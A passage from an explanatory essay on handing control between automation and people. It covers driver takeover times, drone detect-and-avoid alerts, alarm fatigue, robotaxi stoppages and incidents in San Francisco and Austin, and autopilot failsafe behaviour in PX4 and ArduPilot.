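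Most of these experiments also test people who know that a request is coming. In two 2025 studies at Delft University of Technology, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* and *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, each participant took over nine times, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) tested 37 participants with 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice and a countdown display. Such designs are good for comparing alerts, but they provide little evidence of how someone would respond to their first takeover request after reading for an hour on an empty motorway.

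Figures from real cars are scarce, and those available are lower. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers. I would not assume ordinary drivers respond as quickly, since people testing a prototype are probably watching for it to fail.

### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Researchers disagree on when a driver has taken over. Some measure the response time until the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button. Others measure it until the first deliberate input, typically when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition, because getting hands and feet into position is largely a reflex and takes about the same time in most situations.

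Neither measure shows whether the driver knows what is in the next lane. Psychologists use the term *situation awareness* for perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means and predicting what it will do next. A driver can grab the wheel in a second without having any of this awareness. The United Nations regulation therefore requires a driver who answers a demand by taking hold of the wheel to be attentive as well. The car checks this by detecting whether the driver's eyes or head are directed at the road or the mirrors. This check detects a driver who is still looking at a phone, but it can't confirm that a driver who is looking at the road understands what is happening there.

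Dense traffic can delay a driver's response more than distraction does. Körber and colleagues, whose results Liang and colleagues tabulate, found that younger drivers in light traffic took 2.58 seconds to respond when they had no other task and 2.76 seconds when they were talking on the phone. In dense traffic, they took 3.52 seconds even with no other task.

In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), 38 drivers in a simulator took over from the automation when either a pedestrian walked into the road or a crashed vehicle blocked a lane. Before the takeover request, they had been doing nothing, holding a conversation or performing a memory task. The time from a driver's first input until the car was clear of the hazard was longer and more variable with the moving pedestrian than with the crashed vehicle. The secondary tasks had smaller effects on how drivers handled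 the car. However, the participants were mostly young and the simulator recorded vehicle data only once a second, so the experiment could easily have missed small effects of distraction. It also didn't test tasks that take drivers' eyes off the road or occupy their hands, which slow people most.

A time budget therefore has to cover the manoeuvre as well as the first response. Many experiments allow seven seconds, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers still had low situation awareness with that much notice. Liang and colleagues compared the budgets researchers had recommended (5 to 15 seconds) with the takeover times in the same studies. On average, drivers needed 2.65 seconds to respond, and the recommended budgets left another 6 seconds. The total of about 8.7 seconds is rough because the researchers used different tests of whether a budget was long enough. The UN's ten seconds is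 slightly longer than this total, but shorter than some of the researchers recommended.

Earlier requests are not always better, because drivers may take a request that comes long before any visible problem for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer. A driver holding a tablet in heavy traffic would then get more notice than one watching an empty road. The car can give that extra notice only if it detects the problem early enough, and many of the difficult cases are unexpected.

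### Alerts for remote pilots

Because a remote pilot cannot look out of a window for other aircraft, larger drones use a *detect-and-avoid* system. It finds nearby traffic with sensors, shows it on the pilot's display and warns if the drone is about to lose *well clear*, the minimum separation from other aircraft. RTCA, a US body that writes aviation equipment standards, published a first standard for these systems in 2017. Under its definition, a drone loses well clear some time before any collision, when another aircraft is within 450 feet (137 m) vertically and is due to pass within 0.66 nautical miles (1.2 km) in roughly 35 seconds or less.

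The standard has three main levels of alert:

| Alert | Spoken message | Time before losing well clear | What the pilot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive (yellow) | "Traffic, Monitor" | 55 s | Watch the other aircraft, which is not a threat on its present course |
| Corrective (yellow) | "Traffic, Avoid" | 55 s | Agree a manoeuvre with air traffic control, then turn, climb or descend |
| Warning (red) | "Traffic, Maneuver Now" | 25 s | Manoeuvre immediately and tell air traffic control afterwards |

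The preventive alert uses a wider vertical margin of 700 feet, so it covers aircraft that would pass safely but closely. RTCA has since revised the standard, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA updates UAS DAA safety standards*.

The difference between the last two levels is whether the pilot has time to talk to a controller first. NASA researchers tested how much the red warning helps. Monk, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance*, had 15 experienced pilots fly a simulated MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, through four 45-minute scenarios with 15 conflicts in each. One group got only yellow alerts, another also heard the spoken warning, and a third got the full warning with the red symbol. The groups differed most in the severe conflicts, where the first alert came 15 or 25 seconds before the drone would lose well clear:

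| Severe conflicts | Yellow alerts only | Spoken warning added | Full warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot began entering a command | 5.95 s | 3.75 s | 3.05 s |
| Pilot sent the command to the drone | 12.64 s | 8.90 s | 8.06 s |
| Pilot tried to contact the controller first | 76% | 42% | 12% |
| Drone lost well clear | 47.1% | 40.8% | 15.5% |

Pilots who did not get the warning mostly failed because they took the right steps in the wrong order. Of the 43 losses of well clear in the yellow-only group, 39 happened because the pilot called the controller when there was no longer time. The full warning indicated both that something was wrong and what to do. The percentages are uncertain because each group had only a few pilots, and two pilots with one bad run each account for many of the losses in the middle group. When the first alert came at least 35 seconds ahead, each group lost well clear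 only once.

With the full warning, the pilots began to respond in about three seconds, much like the drivers in the takeover studies. They then took another five seconds to enter and send the new course or altitude, whereas a driver can swerve by turning the wheel. In the 15-second conflicts, more than half the available time had passed before the drone received the command and could begin to turn. A faster way to enter commands might therefore save more time than a louder alarm.

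### Why supervision gets worse with practice at doing nothing

The NASA pilots had a conflict every three minutes on average, which kept them alert, but real supervision is mostly waiting. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch for failures and take over when one occurs, and people are poorly suited to both tasks.

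Bainbridge cited wartime and post-war research on vigilance, which found that even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Skills also fade without use, yet the operator takes over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job is harder than normal. The operator also needs time to understand what the machine is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a driver under the UN regulation may have ten seconds to take over.

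With an alarm, the operator no longer has to watch all the time, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails, which is another long watch for a rare event. The operator also has to trust the alarm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a drone has a real conflict once in 1,000 flight hours and gives a needless alert once in 50. A person supervising twenty such drones gets a needless alert every two and a half hours and a real one every 50 hours. About 95% of the alerts are needless, so ignoring one is nearly always harmless. This is how *alarm fatigue* develops, in which people respond slowly to alarms or stop responding because so many have been false or unimportant.

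One remedy is to downgrade the less important alerts. *Evaluating the Preventive Alert Function for UAS Detect and Avoid Systems* tested this by lowering the preventive alert from a caution to an advisory, the level below. Pilots were less likely to notice the other aircraft before a more serious alert came, but they didn't lose well clear more often or take longer to manoeuvre. This suggests that designers can remove some interruptions with little effect on separation or response time, at least where a later alert still leaves enough time to act.

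Bainbridge's suggestions included regular practice, either controlling the system by hand or using a simulator, and automation that fails obviously instead of hiding a growing problem. She also said a machine should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight has to be kept stable instead, and if a failure develops too fast for a person to respond, the automatic response has to be reliable. The UN regulation follows her advice on automatic shutdown, since the car can stop without the driver's help.

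Moving the person out of the vehicle makes some of these problems worse. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might make a minimal risk manoeuvre, and examine what a remote operator has to do next. The operator must work out what happened, check that the cause has gone and plan how the car can rejoin the traffic. They may have to do this with incomplete data and right after a long spell with little to do. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely but expect fewer as operators gain experience.

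One of the reasons on their list is a lost radio connection, which also cuts the operator off. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, give the example of a car that calls a remote operator because it cannot handle a construction site. If the connection fails halfway through, the operator cannot steer and the car is somewhere its software was not designed for. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre unaided, so that the operator helps it keep going but its safety does not depend on them.

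### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Remote supervision saves little labour unless each person can look after several vehicles. A common estimate in robotics, called *fan-out*, starts from how long a machine can run without help and how long each intervention takes:

Number of machines = (time without help ÷ time per intervention) + 1

If a drone can fly for nine minutes unaided and then needs one minute of attention, one person could in theory handle ten. But that person would be constantly busy, and the arrangement would work only if no two drones needed attention at the same time.

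The best direct evidence here is a NASA simulation, *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, in which 16 pilots controlled one, three or five drones while avoiding scripted conflicts and carrying out a sensor mission. They kept the drones well clear of other traffic even with five, which surprised the researchers, but their efficiency at the mission fell drastically as the number of drones rose. The pilots seem to have put safety ahead of the mission. Nobody controlled more than five drones, so the experiment did not establish an upper limit, and a pilot with no sensor mission might manage more.

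Simultaneous alerts are harder to handle. In the earlier NASA study, pilots with the full warning took about eight seconds to send a command. If three drones gave a red warning at once and the pilot handled them one at a time at that speed, the third command would go out after 24 seconds, one second before that drone lost well clear. A fourth command would be too late. The drones would also need time to turn, so the practical limit could be two.

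Simultaneous requests for help are more common than an average workload suggests, because the same event can affect many vehicles. A thunderstorm or a network fault can leave a whole fleet needing help at once, as happened when a power cut in San Francisco caused a backlog of requests from robotaxis. However many drones the law allows per operator, someone who can comfortably supervise twenty when little is happening may be able to help only two or three in the same half-minute. The others need an automatic response that is safe without human attention.

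## Is a driverless car safe once it has stopped?

Under Regulation 157, a car whose driver does not respond stops and stays there until a person drives it away. A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat. Its software chooses where to stop, and the car stays there until the software can continue, someone helps over a radio link, or someone comes to move it.

### Stop, pull over or carry on

Stopping in the lane is the simplest response to a fault because it needs little more than working brakes. A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 4 m/s² stops in about seven seconds, but it then becomes an obstacle in the road. Pulling over gets the car out of the way, but the car has to steer, see what is beside it and find a free space, and it keeps moving for longer with a fault. The car can also carry on with reduced ability, perhaps slowly to the next exit, which engineers call limping. Limping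 2 km at 40 km/h takes three minutes, and other drivers have to deal with a slow car the whole way.

The best response to a failure depends on the road and on what has failed. Kröger and Brettin consider a stop in a motorway lane generally unsafe, because other traffic is moving so much faster. In a city the difference in speed is smaller and drivers are more used to stopped vehicles. Brettin and colleagues describe earlier simulations from which several of their team concluded that braking in a straight line could be unsafe even there. In these simulations, a remotely driven car loses its connection on a city street and brakes with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted.

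### How much risk is minimal?

A minimal risk condition is the least risky option a car has left, even if every option is dangerous. A car that stops in the middle lane of a foggy motorway may have had no better option, but its passengers are still in serious danger. Brettin and colleagues therefore reserve the term "safe state" for a state that poses no unreasonable risk, and note that a minimal risk condition may not qualify.

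The loose definition of "minimal risk condition" also affects how developers classify their cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of driving automation in J3016. At level 3, a person has to be ready to take over. At level 4, the automated driving system has to reach a minimal risk condition without help, but that condition can vary with the failure and the surroundings. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in an essay published by Stanford CIS (2022) that this makes level 4 circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever the system can manage at the time, a system that can only stop in its lane always achieves it, and no system is left at level 3.

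Smith proposes splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best the car can actually do, given any faults in the driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the road. The *expected* condition is what a working driving system should achieve in that vehicle on that road. Three cases show the difference:

- A driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and the car cannot reach the shoulder. Stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected.
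- A blizzard or a crash blocks a narrow road for everyone. Again, stopping in the lane meets both definitions.
- A collision with a deer destroys sensors, and the car can no longer tell whether its way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed.

The second definition implies that a car that cannot finish its trip should at least stop outside any active lane, unless the road or a part of the vehicle other than the driving system prevents it. A developer who calls a system level 4 promises that it will reliably do this.

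Smith admits that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. The proposal also does not specify how often a system may fail before regulators should take it off the road. But it would stop a developer from counting every halt in a traffic lane as a success, which matters most for a fleet whose cars halt often.

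### The Cruise car that moved again

A car can also do harm by trying to get out of the lane. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. It drove forward about 6 m at up to roughly 11 km/h with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

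Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible, and Smith's floor would usually require it. Here the car should have stayed where it first stopped, even though it was in a traffic lane. The software had a rule for what to do after a collision but no reliable way to identify the kind of collision. The engineering firm Exponent, working for Cruise's lawyers, found that a side camera had captured the woman's legs but that the software had not kept track of her. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

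California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stopped after a collision like this one. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the company never recovered and eventually ceased operations.

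### Leaving the stopped state

Rules cover how a driverless car should stop in much more detail than how it should start again. European Union rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a human operator, or both confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. Under ISO 23793-1, an international standard from 2024, resuming always requires a person. According to Kröger and Brettin, neither the rules nor the standards specify what to do if the cause remains, or if the car still works but has lost a backup system.

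The cause of the stop determines whether waiting will help. A car can wait for a cloudburst to pass, but waiting will not fix a broken sensor. Kröger and Brettin sort their nearly 30 causes into three groups. The largest covers failures and changes within the conditions the car was designed for, including sensor faults, software errors, power failure, a lost radio connection, flash ice, fog banks and passengers interfering with the controls. Another covers cases where the car reaches the limits of those conditions, for example when the driver of a private car does not take over in time. The third covers events the designers did not foresee or had judged too unlikely to plan for.

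For five of the causes, groups of up to eight experts drew *scenario trees*. Each tree starts from the cause and branches at yes-or-no questions, such as whether a backup worked, until it reaches an outcome. In most branches, the car stopped safely. In some, it would have kept driving, breaking traffic rules or going outside its design limits, which suggests that someone outside the car may need to watch for failures the car does not report. Even a stop on the hard shoulder could become unsafe as traffic changed.

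The hardest decisions concern a car stopped in a motorway lane. A remote operator can try to move it to the shoulder, but the connection may drop halfway, or the faulty car may swerve into a faster lane. Drivers who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to move. Kröger and Brettin conclude that the operator may have to choose between leaving the car where it is and risking harm by moving it, when neither is acceptable. They suggest not letting the car drive itself anywhere that the only stop it could make would be unacceptable. Applied strictly, that might rule out a long bridge with no hard shoulder.

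These findings come from brainstorming and include no probabilities, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. The analysis also covers only privately owned cars. Kröger and Brettin note that fleets have additional problems, such as a shoulder with no room for several stopped vehicles.

### Waiting for an answer in San Francisco

Robotaxi companies rely heavily on *remote assistance*, in which a person at a distance gives advice or approval to a vehicle that still drives itself. This differs from *remote driving*, in which the person steers and brakes. A car needs a safe place to wait for advice, and many Waymo cars did not have one on 20 December 2025.

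A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting in traffic for an answer. Fortune (2025) described cars stopping in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

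ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reported that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is about one stoppage for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some may have happened elsewhere. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives a similar figure for the number of cars that stopped, but this is less plausible because it would be more than half of Waymo's fleet across all its cities. According to the SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

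The city also struggled to reach Waymo. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for emergency crews, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. and told its cars to pull over and park.

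At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its whole fleet, and that the outage had overwhelmed the system (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). Rough arithmetic suggests that the number of staff was only part of the problem. If the 7,000 crossings were spread evenly over five hours, there were about 23 a minute. Even if every crossing had produced a request, 70 people could have kept up as long as each request took less than three minutes. Requests probably came in bursts, and the same staff were serving other cities, so queues would have formed even if requests took well under three minutes each.

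The cars may have been unable to reach staff for help. CBS News reported that they lost contact when the mobile network failed. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raises two other possibilities: the cars' software may have rejected the advice it received, or Waymo may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Smith also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order, which a company that handles each request separately could miss. In Smith's view, a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it simply pauses in an active lane while it waits for help, in a way a human driver would not.

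Experts drew opposite lessons about human oversight. Cyprus Mail reported that Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup for a catastrophic failure. In press coverage of the March hearing, Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, said the cars could have pulled over unaided and blamed regulators for requiring a mobile connection. Both concerns have some merit. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, before hundreds of cars could need one at once. A car that can park itself while it waits depends much less on a quick reply.

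Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they cross dark intersections more decisively, and has promised better emergency procedures. These changes address power cuts more directly than other emergencies. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars got stuck in heavy holiday traffic in San Francisco until their batteries ran out and tow trucks had to remove several of them, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

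### A stopped car in an ambulance's way

In Austin, Texas, in 2026, a Waymo car obstructed an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in which three people died, including the gunman. The car was on its way to pick up a passenger nearby. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that the car came to a blocked road, began a U-turn and "briefly yielded" when an ambulance appeared mid-turn. Video shows the car sideways across the road. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes it then inching forward without clearing the way. A police officer spoke to the company through the car's speaker, got in and drove it away. The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* quotes a witness who said the car had blocked the road "for a couple of minutes".

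The head of the local ambulance service did not believe the obstruction had affected any patient. More than 20 units responded, and the first arrived within 57 seconds. If only one ambulance had been on the way, a two-minute delay could have mattered a great deal.

If Waymo's account is right, the car stopped to give way to an ambulance, as drivers are supposed to, and not because of a fault or as a minimal risk manoeuvre. Stopping is often the right way to give way at the side of the road, but not when the car is across it. A human driver would probably have finished the turn or pulled into a driveway. The officer's solution also required someone nearby who was free to drive the car. In Dallas, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*).

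San Francisco's fire department logged about 50 written reports of driverless cars interfering with its work in 2023 alone, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Some cars blocked the way to an emergency or the entrance to a fire station, and others drove into or close to a scene where crews were working.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 entries from news stories, hearings and official documents, and sorts them by whether perception, planning or control failed. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's narrow North Beach streets in 2023 and could not move. In another, cars that pulled over because of severe weather in Austin partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Tandon and colleagues argue that cars need to recognise who has authority at a scene, understand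 gestures and spoken instructions, and accept guidance from people there.

The table supports that argument for some of the cases, but it is small and mixed. Five of the 11 entries come from one hearing, one concerns a food-delivery robot, and several describe vehicles that failed to stop or moved when they should have stayed still. These include the Cruise case, where stopping was the right response. The table doesn't give the number of trips or miles driven, so it cannot show how common these failures are.

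### Would steering be better?

Stopping can also be the wrong choice before a collision. The engineers from MIT and Cornell suggested after their 2007 crash that a car should leave its lane if that would avoid an impact. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) tested the idea in simulation in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*. A truck pulls out at a T-junction and blocks the road. The approaching car can brake, or it can steer around the truck in either a *dodge*, where the tyres keep their grip, or a controlled *drift*, where the car slides sideways.

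Arab and colleagues used two standard methods of hazard analysis to list ways the system could cause harm: failing to swerve, swerving needlessly, swerving at the wrong moment, or ending the manoeuvre too early or too late. They then modelled how the car moves between states such as normal driving, imminent collision and failed manoeuvre, and used that model to generate test scenarios. In each scenario, a planning program tried many paths, including some that ended in a stop or a slower impact.

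They ran 1,880 simulations. The main comparison uses 1,165 combinations of speed (30 to 72 km/h) and time to collision (0.25 to 2.95 seconds) on a dry road. Steering avoided 81% of the collisions and braking alone 45%. The mean impact speed was 18.9 km/h with braking, 9.3 km/h with dodging and 9.0 km/h with drifting. The table shows how the success rate varied:

| Conditions | Dodge | Braking alone |
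|---|---|---|
| 30–40 km/h | 96% | 65% |
| 41–56 km/h | 83% | 46% |
| 57–72 km/h | 46% | 18% |
| Up to 0.7 s to collision | 26% | 15% |
| 0.7–1.3 s | 77% | 47% |
| More than 1.3 s | 100% | 87% |

Steering helps most when the car has about a second to act. With less time, usually neither steering nor braking works, and with more, braking is nearly as good and much simpler. The overall figures depend on the mix of combinations included, because the average weights them all equally, however often each occurs on real roads.

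The car also needs a wide enough gap to steer into. In eight runs that varied the width of the gap, dodging failed every time in the narrow gap and succeeded every time in the wide one. On very slippery roads, no manoeuvre avoided the truck with one second's warning. In the simulations, the sensors always locate the truck and the edges of the road correctly. In real traffic, a false activation could send the car into another lane or out of control, which may be worse than braking unnecessarily. The results are a good reason to give a car the option to steer, provided it has reliable evidence that the space beside it is empty.

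### What crash rates leave out

The strongest evidence for driverless cars comes from whole fleets. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes. A separate analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

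These figures include crashes in which another driver hits a stopped robotaxi. If such crashes were common, a reduction this large would be hard to achieve, so stopping in traffic has probably not cancelled out the benefit of replacing human drivers. The evidence on deaths is weaker because deaths are rare. At the recent US rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, 270 million miles of human driving would lead to only three or four. Waymo also made the comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable.

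Crash rates do not include ambulance delays, near misses, or collisions between two other cars that swerve around a stalled robotaxi without touching it. Nearly 1,600 long stoppages in one day could therefore leave the injury-crash rate unchanged. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, as well as disruption to emergency crews.

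Some in the industry already treat obstruction as a separate problem. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* proposes 12 criteria for deciding whether any company's automated driving system is ready for release, and lists "impeded progress" separately from predicted collision risk. Useful public measures might be the minutes that robotaxis block a lane per million miles driven, or the number of emergency runs they delay per year. With such figures, a city could weigh the crashes that robotaxis prevent against the delays they cause. The comparison might well favour the robotaxis, but a low crash rate alone is not enough to show that.

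### Stopping when someone says so

Waymo's freeway problems in November 2026 were mostly the opposite of those in the blackout, because its cars kept going where people had closed the road or told traffic to hold back. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction zone on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reported that video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Kelety (2026) gives the dates of both incidents in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

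On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered work zones. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they would not have raised its injury-crash rate, even though road workers depend on every driver staying outside the cones.

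Waymo's earlier fixes had not worked reliably. It had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar incidents. According to the filing, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second explanation points to a risk in letting a car steer out of trouble, since a lane may be empty because people are working in it. On 6 November, Waymo also limited the conditions in which its cars used freeways so that they would encounter fewer closures. Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, bringing the total since 1 October to 11, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

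Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. The recall for closed lanes did not yet have a remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car had been obeying a police officer's directions at an intersection until something temporarily hid the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. A human driver would normally assume that an officer hidden by a passing van is still there and that the order to wait still applies. Waymo had already finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November.

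Regulators now have more ways to respond. According to Freedom Bunker, rules that California adopted in April 2026 let the DMV restrict part of a fleet's operations and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. The DMV has restricted Waymo in this way, banning it from freeways until it shows that it has corrected the problems. Texas now requires licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). In July, NHTSA said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from their makers (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). A bill in Congress would make companies accountable for emergency hotlines and for training first responders. Waymo already had a hotline on the night of the blackout, so the bill would help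 most if it also limited how long a dispatcher can be left on hold.

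## What does a drone do instead of stopping?

A drone can wait only as long as it can stay in the air, whereas a stranded robotaxi can wait for hours while its company works out what to do, even if it is holding up an ambulance. If the drone loses its radio link or runs low on power, its software has to start some other manoeuvre, and any of those available can fail.

### Staying up takes energy

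A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so it waits by flying in circles. If its motor fails, it can glide, but it loses height. A *multirotor*, a drone held up by several propellers, can stop and hover. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, uses the same stopping-distance formula as for a car. From 15 m/s, braking at a gentle 3 m/s², a multirotor needs 37.5 m to stop. Unlike a stopped car, which can switch off its engine, a hovering multirotor uses roughly as much power as it does when moving.

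Cutting the power makes a multirotor fall. From 60 m, it hits the ground in about 3.5 seconds at more than 120 km/h, ignoring air resistance. PX4 has a kill switch that does this, the closest equivalent on a drone to a factory's emergency stop button. The motors restart if the pilot flips the switch back within five seconds, but a drone falling from 60 m crashes before then.

Drones that take off vertically and then fly on wings can lose lift during the change. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's summaries of drone accidents for April and May (AAIB, 2026) include a Tekever AR3 that stalled this way in Wales. The remote pilot had missed a check that it was flying fast enough. An observer triggered the parachute, but it did not have time to inflate. A day later, also in Wales, another drone's motors shut down while it hovered, and it came down in the water.

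### How an autopilot ranks its options

Most failsafes, or pre-set responses, are versions of four actions:

| Response | Typical trigger | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold (hover or circle) | Lost link, or a fault that may clear | A position estimate and spare power | The drone uses up the power it needs to get home |
| Return to home | Lost link or low battery | Satellite positioning, a correct home point, a clear path and enough power | It hits an obstacle or cannot make headway against the wind |
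| Land where it is | Nearly empty battery, or no way to return | Clear ground below | It comes down on a road, a roof or water |
| Terminate the flight | Loss of control, or leaving the permitted area | Empty ground below, or a parachute and enough height | It falls on someone |

PX4 ranks its failsafe actions from least to most severe: ignore the fault, warn the pilot, hold, return, land, switch off the motors, and terminate. Unlike switching off the motors, termination can also release a parachute. If two faults happen together, the drone takes the more severe action. For example, suppose an operator has set the drone to return if it loses its connection to the hand-held controller and to land if it loses its connection to the ground station. If both connections fail, the drone lands.

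The ranking is simple and predictable, so it is easy to test. But a more severe action is not always safer, and the order stays the same whatever is below the drone. Landing immediately is sensible over a field but could be the worst choice over a motorway or a lake. The operator has to think about this before take-off, just as the designer of a factory machine has to think through its emergency stop in advance.

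When a PX4 drone under manual control loses the controller's signal, it keeps flying according to the last stick position until a timer runs out. The manual says to keep this timer short, since a drone flying at 15 m/s travels another 15 m every second. Most failsafes then start with a hold, which gives the pilot time to notice and intervene. Moving the sticks during the hold has no effect. The pilot has to switch flight modes to take over, which an alarmed pilot may not remember.

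As the battery drains, a drone using the setting PX4 recommends first warns the pilot, then returns, and finally lands wherever it is. With ArduPilot, another widely used open-source autopilot, a drone that should return but has no good position estimate lands instead, according to ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe*. A pilot can cancel the response by changing flight mode, but the failsafe will not trigger again unless the operator has set up a second battery level.

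### What a return needs

A drone can fly home only if it has its current position and the position of its home point. It normally gets both from satellite positioning, and records the home point before or at take-off. ArduPilot's *RTL Mode (Return To Launch)*, which covers fixed-wing aircraft, warns pilots to wait for a satellite fix before arming the motors, because the autopilot first sets the home position when it gets that fix. A pilot who doesn't wait may take off with no home point or a wrong one.

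The drone also needs a clear path, and most autopilots try to get one by climbing first. PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)* gives a default return height of 60 m, while ArduPilot's *RTL Mode* gives 15 m for multirotors, which is lower than many trees. Flying home higher clears more obstacles, but a drone beside a building or under a cable may hit it during the climb. The operator has to choose a height that suits the site.

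A fixed-wing drone returning home cannot descend vertically onto its take-off point, so PX4 normally has it fly to a landing approach that the operator has programmed. Without one, it circles by default until a person takes over and lands it. A pilot who recalled the drone because of bad weather can do this, but nobody can take over if the drone returned because it lost its link and the link stays down.

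Recent versions of PX4 also plan a route home around *geofences*, the stored boundaries that a drone is programmed not to cross. If the software cannot find such a route, the drone flies straight home. If the straight route crosses a geofence where the operator has chosen termination, the drone may terminate its flight on the way home. PX4 disables termination by default, partly because it is dangerous.

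If a multirotor flying automatically loses its position estimate, PX4 tries a return, then a controlled landing, and finally a descent without correction for drift. A fixed-wing drone in the same situation banks at a constant angle and circles for a set time, in case the signal comes back, before it descends. The circles drift with the wind, so one minute of circling in a 10 m/s wind moves the drone 600 m.

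### What waiting costs

Wind can make the journey home much longer than the journey out. Flying straight into it:

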